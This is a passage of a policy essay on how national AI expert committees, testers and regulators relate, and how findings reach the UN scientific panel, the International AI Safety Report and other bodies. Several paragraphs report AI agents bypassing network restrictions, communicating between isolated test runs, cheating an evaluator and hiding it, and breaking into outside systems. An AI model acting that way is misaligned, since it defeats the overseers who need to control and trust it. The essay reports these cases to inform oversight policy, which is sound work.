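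Publication lets outsiders check a committee's reasoning and makes a warning harder to ignore. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the AI Security Institute to publish its letter to him and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. An institute can publish the type and severity of a weakness it found, and send any details that would help attackers only to the developer and the authorities.

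### When the government has to answer

British ministers normally reply to parliamentary committees within about two months, but a reply doesn't guarantee action. In January 2025 the government agreed with a Commons committee that Britain needed a law for the most powerful AI models (Society for Computers and Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). It also promised to put its safety institute on a statutory footing (Radmore, *Government responds on governance of AI*). When an MP asked six months later whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister, Clark, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems and made no commitment (*AI Security Institute*, 2025).

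Parliament's human rights committee again called for a statutory footing in September 2026. The government made no commitments by its deadline to respond, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

Britain's climate law created the Climate Change Committee as an independent adviser and requires the government to respond to its annual progress report by a set date. An AI law could similarly require ministers to accept or reject each of an expert committee's recommendations, give reasons, and say who will carry out the ones they accept, so that they could not simply ignore a warning.

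### Whether testers should also enforce

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and counted 144 public bodies involved in governing AI. Only 31 were created for AI. The rest are older bodies, of which 84 have since received a formal AI mandate and 29 do work that affects AI without one.

Four of the 31 AI bodies have enforcement powers: the EU AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan AI commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. Among all 144 bodies, the share is 48 percent, so more than half of the older ones must have such powers. The people who know most about AI models therefore tend to work in different places from the officials who can give orders. Of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds.

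The British business committee recommends that ministers decide what risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute supply technical evidence, and a separate new regulator enforce the limits. The regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the institute itself to become the regulator. OpenAI has also suggested giving the institute a central role in a new British regime, according to Mondaq.

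Separating expert bodies from regulators may make companies more open, because a developer has less to fear from showing a model without safeguards to scientists who can't fine it. It also avoids a conflict of interest, since a regulator that has approved a model may be reluctant to find later that it was unsafe. For a similar reason, the US Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s.

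Having one office both test AI systems and set safety standards avoids delay and the loss of information between offices. A country with few AI engineers also then needs only one team of them. America's road safety agency already does both jobs for cars, running crash tests and setting safety standards. CAISSI shows what can happen to a separate tester when nobody has to act on its findings.

Separate bodies for testing and regulating AI seem better for a country with enough experts, if the law connects them. The US transport department has 90 days to reply in writing to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board. An AI regulator would need a much shorter deadline. If testers found that a model could break into hospital systems, the regulator might have ten days to order a fix or explain publicly why it would not. Whether or not the two bodies are separate, testers would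 also need a legal right to examine the model. The business committee listed the lack of such a right among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards.

### How China divides the work

China has no single specialised body like CAISSI. According to Lee and Hedlin, the agencies that share power over technology companies include the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans economic policy. The Cyberspace Administration has recently demanded safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. Officials from the Administration and the Commission have also visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

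Several agencies can notice different kinds of harm, but none necessarily knows about all of them. One might learn that a model is good at hacking while another is encouraging companies to adopt it. Lee and Hedlin suggest a clearer division of responsibilities, in which the Cyberspace Administration would set safety and reporting requirements, technical bodies would develop tests, and the planning commission would weigh the effects on investment. The commerce ministry would remain responsible for technology exports.

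The Chinese company Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI have developed a possible system for deciding when to release a model's weights. Developers could fully release green models. Yellow models would need a staged release, controlled access for approved researchers, or hosting on the developer's own servers while evaluation continued. Developers would halt the release of red models until a review. A government could adopt these categories only if it had experts who could decide which one a model belonged in.

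### What a small state can do

A country with only a handful of AI specialists can't examine every frontier model, but it can work out what foreign findings mean for its own hospitals, banks and power stations. A four-person office would be enough to start. One person could scan for early signs of risk, an engineer could test products used locally, a third could work with existing regulators, and the fourth could run a panel of outside experts paid by the day. Every three months, the office could send a short list of risks to a named minister, who would be required to respond.

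The engineer wouldn't have to invent every test. Singapore has published testing tools that cover dangerous abilities and specific technical attacks. New South Wales asks its government agencies whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception. A small state could adapt these tools and questions to its own language and software. Foreign testers are unlikely to check, for example, whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in a language with few speakers.

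Larger institutes can help with the rest. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise. But the Mythos 5.1 case shows the danger of relying on one partner, because if Britain loses access to a model, so does every country that depends on British tests. A small office should therefore get results from several institutes. It can also test open-weight models without permission from a company or another government, because anyone can download them. These models tend to lag behind the frontier, but criminals can remove their safeguards.

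## How national findings reach international bodies

National expert committees have no single international body to send their assessments to. The UN runs a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI. A separate group of scientists writes the International AI Safety Report, with advice from government nominees. National AI safety institutes have their own network, the OECD has expert groups, and China has promoted a new organisation based on an agreement signed in Shanghai.

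| Body | What a country can contribute | Who decides what to do with it | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Candidates, published research, comments in the General Assembly | The panel's 40 members | A yearly report and shorter briefs |
| UN Global Dialogue | Statements by ministers, officials and experts | Two co-chairs | A summary of the discussion |
| International AI Safety Report | One adviser | The chair and the writers | A scientific report without recommendations |
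| Network of safety institutes | Test methods, staff and results | The institutes taking part | Shared methods and joint results |
| OECD expert groups | Experts, data and examples of policy | Committees of government delegates | Definitions, reports and common formats |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not yet clear | Probably its member governments | Not yet clear |

### How the UN chose its panel

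In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote. The resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. Experts could apply through an open call, and governments could nominate candidates. Three UN bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. The Secretary-General then gave the Assembly a list of 40 names, one for each place.

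The panel's members come from 37 countries, co-chair Maria Ressa said (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026), so 156 UN member states have no citizen on it. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the global north and south had roughly equal numbers of members (Devex's *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*).

When the Assembly voted on the appointments in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

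Her first objection doesn't fit this panel well, because the panel can't make rules and the resolution bars it from prescribing policy. Her second is stronger, because although the UN published its selection criteria, the Assembly received only as many names as there were places, so governments couldn't compare the chosen candidates with those rejected.

### What a country can tell the panel

The resolution creates no procedure for national committees to submit findings to the panel, whose task is to synthesise existing research. Governments can give the co-chairs their views in the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel has also promised consultations and offered to take on tasks that member states set.

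A committee's surest way to get a test result to an international body is to publish it. The panel's first report cites a 2026 study of how well AI agents carry out multi-step cyberattacks, by Folkerts and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute. It also cites a European Commission template for reporting serious AI incidents.

This route favours countries that can afford to publish research, and it gives governments no obvious way to share confidential results. For example, the panel can't easily use the US testing centre's newer, unpublished results. Findings about military AI have no route, because the resolution limits the panel to non-military matters. The panel has interpreted this limit to exclude the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military. A committee worried about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen may therefore need to take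 its evidence elsewhere.

### What the panel has found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July and sent it to every UN member state. It cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete had doubled every four to seven months. It also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they had not. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

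The panel described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. It also listed dozens of governance measures already in use, but found little evidence of their effect in practice.

Ressa said the panel was deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific support. This makes the report harder to dismiss, but a single alarming test from one country is unlikely to appear until other researchers have repeated it.

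The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish shorter thematic briefs when something urgent happens. Its first, on 21 September, dealt with OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face, which the companies had made public about two months earlier. According to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents had bypassed network restrictions between May and July, communicated between test runs that should have been separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, all without a human directing the individual steps.

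In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that people could lose control of an AI system if it has the wrong goal, is capable enough to pursue that goal and operates where nothing stops it. He said all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The AI agents involved were in OpenAI's training and evaluation runs, but they broke into real outside systems.

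The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, or when one might happen. It presented safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a strong reason for countries to share what they know. But the brief's main evidence came from the two companies and from METR, a private testing organisation. National committees could have added incidents those three had not seen.

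### What the Geneva dialogue produced

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for discussion. Its formal product under the resolution is a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Governments do not vote on the summary, and it does not bind them.

Some experts had hoped for more, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a framework that governments could negotiate, with shared scientific capacity and a common way to evaluate frontier models. In November, Guterres was still asking states to begin talks on a shared framework.

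Many participants at the meeting worried about depending on technology they neither develop nor fully control, and about having to choose between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired a session on making national rules compatible, said the world had enough AI principles and needed "a common way to prove they're being implemented". She also warned that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13.

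Guterres said that 111 of the countries in the dialogue had never joined any discussion on AI, Noroeste reported. He was probably referring to specialised meetings such as the AI summits, since every UN member could debate the General Assembly's own AI resolutions.

The second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could have more effect than the first. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on priorities. These will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that first called for the panel and the dialogue. The Assembly may also use that review to decide whether either body continues. A national committee that wants a subject on the New York agenda therefore has to persuade its foreign ministry to raise it early in 2027.

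### Advisers to the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives some governments a closer view of the drafting through its advisory panel. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to the panel. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the report, and about 100 experts contributed, with Yoshua Bengio as chair.

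A national committee can send its findings to its country's adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, who can tell the writers about missing evidence or a mistake. The writers can ignore this advice because they have full discretion over the content. Like the UN panel, the report makes no policy recommendations.

Bengio leads the groups behind both reports, and the UN panel's preliminary report cites the 2026 edition of the safety report. A minister who finds the same conclusion in both should check whether both reports rely on the same studies before treating one as independent confirmation of the other.

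### What safety institutes learned from testing together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects engineers who test AI models in different countries, so they can run the same test and compare results. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

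In early 2025, institutes and partner organisations from nine of these members, all except the United States, examined whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore led the work. The participants chose two open-weight models and ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu.

They translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property, and included attempts to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. A language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people also reviewed answers.

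The safeguards varied in strength between languages and kinds of harm, so a good result in English did not guarantee a good result in Telugu. The automatic judge's reliability varied too, and its judgments sometimes differed from those of the human reviewers. The participants concluded that they needed translations suited to local culture, more thorough checks on the automatic judge's instructions, and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

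Two institutes can test an identical model and still report different safety scores if they classify its answers differently. Suppose each asks it the same 200 dangerous questions and gets the same answers. The model refuses 140 times, answers fully 30 times, and refuses but then gives some useful detail 30 times. An institute that counts the mixed answers as safe reports a score of 85 percent, while one that counts them as unsafe reports 70 percent. A minister comparing the two figures might conclude that one country has a safer version of the model.

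In its third exercise, the network tested AI agents, with one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cyberattacks. The participants focused on how to run such tests rather than on how well the models performed. These exercises are better evidence about testing methods than about current dangers, because models have advanced a great deal since 2025. But an institute can apply the lessons to a new model immediately. When it sends a result abroad, it should include the prompts, scoring rules, model version and number of attempts, or share them with foreign testers in confidence.

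### The OECD and the Shanghai organisation

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, has expert groups that study subjects such as AI incidents. Their members come from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Government delegates review the groups' papers, and a committee of member states approves many of them for publication. A national committee can send an expert or a set of cases and may receive a definition its regulator can use, as happened with the 2025 incident reporting format.

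In Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, OECD head Mathias Cormann and other speakers discussed a more active role for international bodies. The proposals included an international incident response centre and open-source safety tools. The OECD is well suited to comparing countries' policies, but the need for committee approval makes it a poor place to send an urgent warning.

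The newest possible route is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025. Governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists the proposal among China's contributions to global governance and recommends a system centred on the UN. The organisation would fit into such a system if it sent its findings to the UN panel, but less well if it built a separate body of evidence for its own members.

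China was not a founding member of the network of safety institutes, so the Shanghai organisation could give other countries better contact with Chinese testers. There is no evidence yet that it will collect national risk assessments. Before sending it an assessment, a government should ask who can read the document and whether the organisation will publish its reply.

### How national findings reach the climate panel

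For more than three decades, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has turned research from many countries into reports that governments accept. If scientists in Bangladesh measure how rising seas push salt into rice fields, their findings can enter an IPCC report in several ways.

Like other IPCC member countries, Bangladesh has a national focal point, an office that handles its correspondence with the panel. When governments agree on the outline of the next report, the focal point can ask for more attention to coastal farming. The IPCC then invites governments and observer organisations to nominate authors, and Bangladesh can nominate one of the scientists. A bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses the authors. A scientist who isn't chosen can still publish the measurements in a journal for the authors to assess.

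IPCC authors write a first draft, and other experts comment on it. Governments and experts then comment on a second draft. The authors must respond to every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and responses. For the first volume of its sixth assessment, published in 2021, 234 authors responded to about 78,000 comments.

Finally, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line and approve it by consensus. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments accept the full report without negotiating each sentence.

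| Step | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| National contact | A focal point for each government | None in the resolution |
| Choice of subjects | Governments agree on the outline | The panel decides, within its mandate |
| Choice of authors | Governments nominate, an elected bureau selects | Open call and nominations, then the Secretary-General recommends and the Assembly appoints |
| Review of drafts | Experts and governments | No government review in the resolution |
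| Approval of the summary | Governments, line by line | The panel's members |
| Time between reports | Six to seven years | One year, with briefs in between |

### Whether governments should have more say

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a scientific panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that these are in tension. Governments trust a panel that responds to their priorities and circumstances, but too much government involvement damages the trust of scientists, who want a panel that can publish uncomfortable evidence. If the panel has no links to governments, however, they may ignore it.

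Developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. The governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so the resolution left many undecided. Oweke negotiated for one side of this dispute, but the IPCC's history supports much of his argument.

Government approval has affected what the IPCC publishes. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures showing emissions by countries' income group from the summary of a report on reducing emissions. The information stayed in the full report, which far fewer politicians read. Governments can also approve a summary and later decline to endorse the report. In October 2018, they approved the summary of a report on 1.5 degrees of warming, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait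 blocked a proposal for the UN climate conference to "welcome" the report.

Line-by-line approval would be worse for AI. Under a consensus rule, the United States could block wording from a panel whose appointment it voted against, and China would have the same power. The process would also be too slow. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling at least every seven months, it would double at least ten times during the six years a report took, and the systems described would be out of date.

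The earlier steps of the IPCC's process carry less risk. The UN panel could publish a list of questions it wants evidence on, ask each government to name a focal point, and give governments four weeks to comment on a draft. It could then publish the comments with its replies and keep the final decision over the text. Governments would know where to send their findings and could see why the panel had rejected any it rejected. Government nominees already take part in the International AI Safety Report without a veto.

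Independence from companies needs as much attention. Oweke notes that four of the panel's forty members work mainly for big American technology firms. The resolution makes members disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their terms, but it doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures. Publishing them would let readers judge whether, for example, a member had helped draft a passage about their employer.

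### Countries with few people to send

A good procedure is of little use to a country that has nobody to run a test or write a submission. Gill illustrated this with the figures mentioned earlier: about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Head Topics, which gave his source as the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, connected the figures with cybersecurity breaches, while Mediafax presented them as teams for AI incidents.

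The teams in this figure are almost certainly computer security teams, which respond to all kinds of hacking. Very few countries have a team only for AI. The figure can't be a count of one national team per country, because the World Bank lists only about 85 high-income economies. It probably includes teams at companies, banks and universities. If it comes from a professional association's membership list, it leaves out teams that never joined.

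High-income countries have roughly twice as many people as low-income ones, but they still have about forty times as many teams per person. Even if the count missed half the teams in low-income countries, the ratio would be about twenty to one. But the figures only measure the ability to deal with a break-in, and probably even fewer countries can test a model.

These countries have evidence that others need. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill told Goldberg that AI risks arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only at the frontier. A clinic in Tanzania, for example, might notice that a chatbot gives dangerous advice on snakebites in Kiswahili but have nobody to report it to.

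A regional committee could supply that person. If eight countries each spared two specialists, they would have a team of sixteen, enough to test products in several languages and write up the results. Kiswahili is spoken across East Africa, so Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could share one set of tests instead of paying for three. Caribbean countries already do something similar in medicine, having merged five regional health institutes into the Caribbean Public Health Agency. The agency began work in 2013 and runs laboratories that small islands could not afford alone.

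Regional committees can also delay or weaken a warning. If all eight governments have to agree before the committee sends a finding abroad, a government trying to attract an AI company could hold the finding back. The committee's rules could let any member send its own finding after ten days, with the others' objections attached.

The UN has begun to offer help through a capacity-building network with 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM (2026). According to Guterres in ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026), the scientific panel published a thematic report on capacity in November, which showed that countries were closing gaps in their ability to evaluate AI systems across languages and cultures.

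The number of centres is a poor measure of what they can do. A centre that trains four engineers to repeat the network's language tests could produce evidence for the panel within a year, but one that teaches civil servants to use chatbots won't. The World Internet Conference recommended giving more countries access to evaluation tools, standard methods and public case studies. Shared tools would lower the cost of a first test, but countries would still need to pay for testers and for computers to run models on. The fund that Guterres proposed could cover both if donors contribute.

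### What to put in a national submission

A submission is most useful when readers in another country can check it and know what to do next. It should state the risk, the evidence, how confident the committee is, what it has withheld and why, and what it wants the recipient to do. The example below continues the hypothetical case of country B, where eleven hospitals reported similar break-ins.

| Part | What to include | Example from country B |
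|---|---|---|
| Risk | One event, who it could harm and how soon | Attackers are using an AI model to break into patient record software. About 60 more hospitals here use the same version and could be attacked within weeks. |
| Evidence | What happened, who observed it and how others can check it | Eleven hospitals reported break-ins in one month. Logs from seven show the same sequence of commands. Our engineers examined the logs themselves. |
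| Confidence | A separate estimate for each main claim, and what would change it | 85 to 95 percent that the seven break-ins share a method. 55 to 70 percent that the attackers used this model. We would lower the second figure if ordinary hacking software produced the same commands. |
| Withheld | What is missing, why, and who may see it | We have left out the hospitals' names to protect their patients, and the commands because the flaw is still open. Institutes that sign a confidentiality agreement can see the commands. |
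| Action requested | A named recipient, a task and a date | We ask institutes with access to the model to test whether these commands get past its refusals, and to reply by 14 March. |

Country B gives two estimates because its claims are not equally certain. If it gave only a single figure of 80 percent, other countries would not see that it has doubts about which model the attackers used, which is the claim they can help to check. Committees that prefer words to numbers should agree on what the words mean. The IPCC, for example, calls a result "likely" only if its probability is at least 66 percent.

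The evidence should also show where each fact came from, so that an international panel does not count the same evidence more than once. If countries B, C and D all warn about the same model, but C and D are relying on B's logs, the panel has only one piece of evidence.

The committee would need to adapt the submission for each body. The network of institutes could receive the full version under a confidentiality agreement, since its members can run the test. The UN panel would need a public version it could cite, probably released after the hospitals had repaired their software. An OECD expert group would find the incident data in the common format more useful. The urgent warning to other hospitals should go through governments' emergency incident channels without waiting for any of these bodies.
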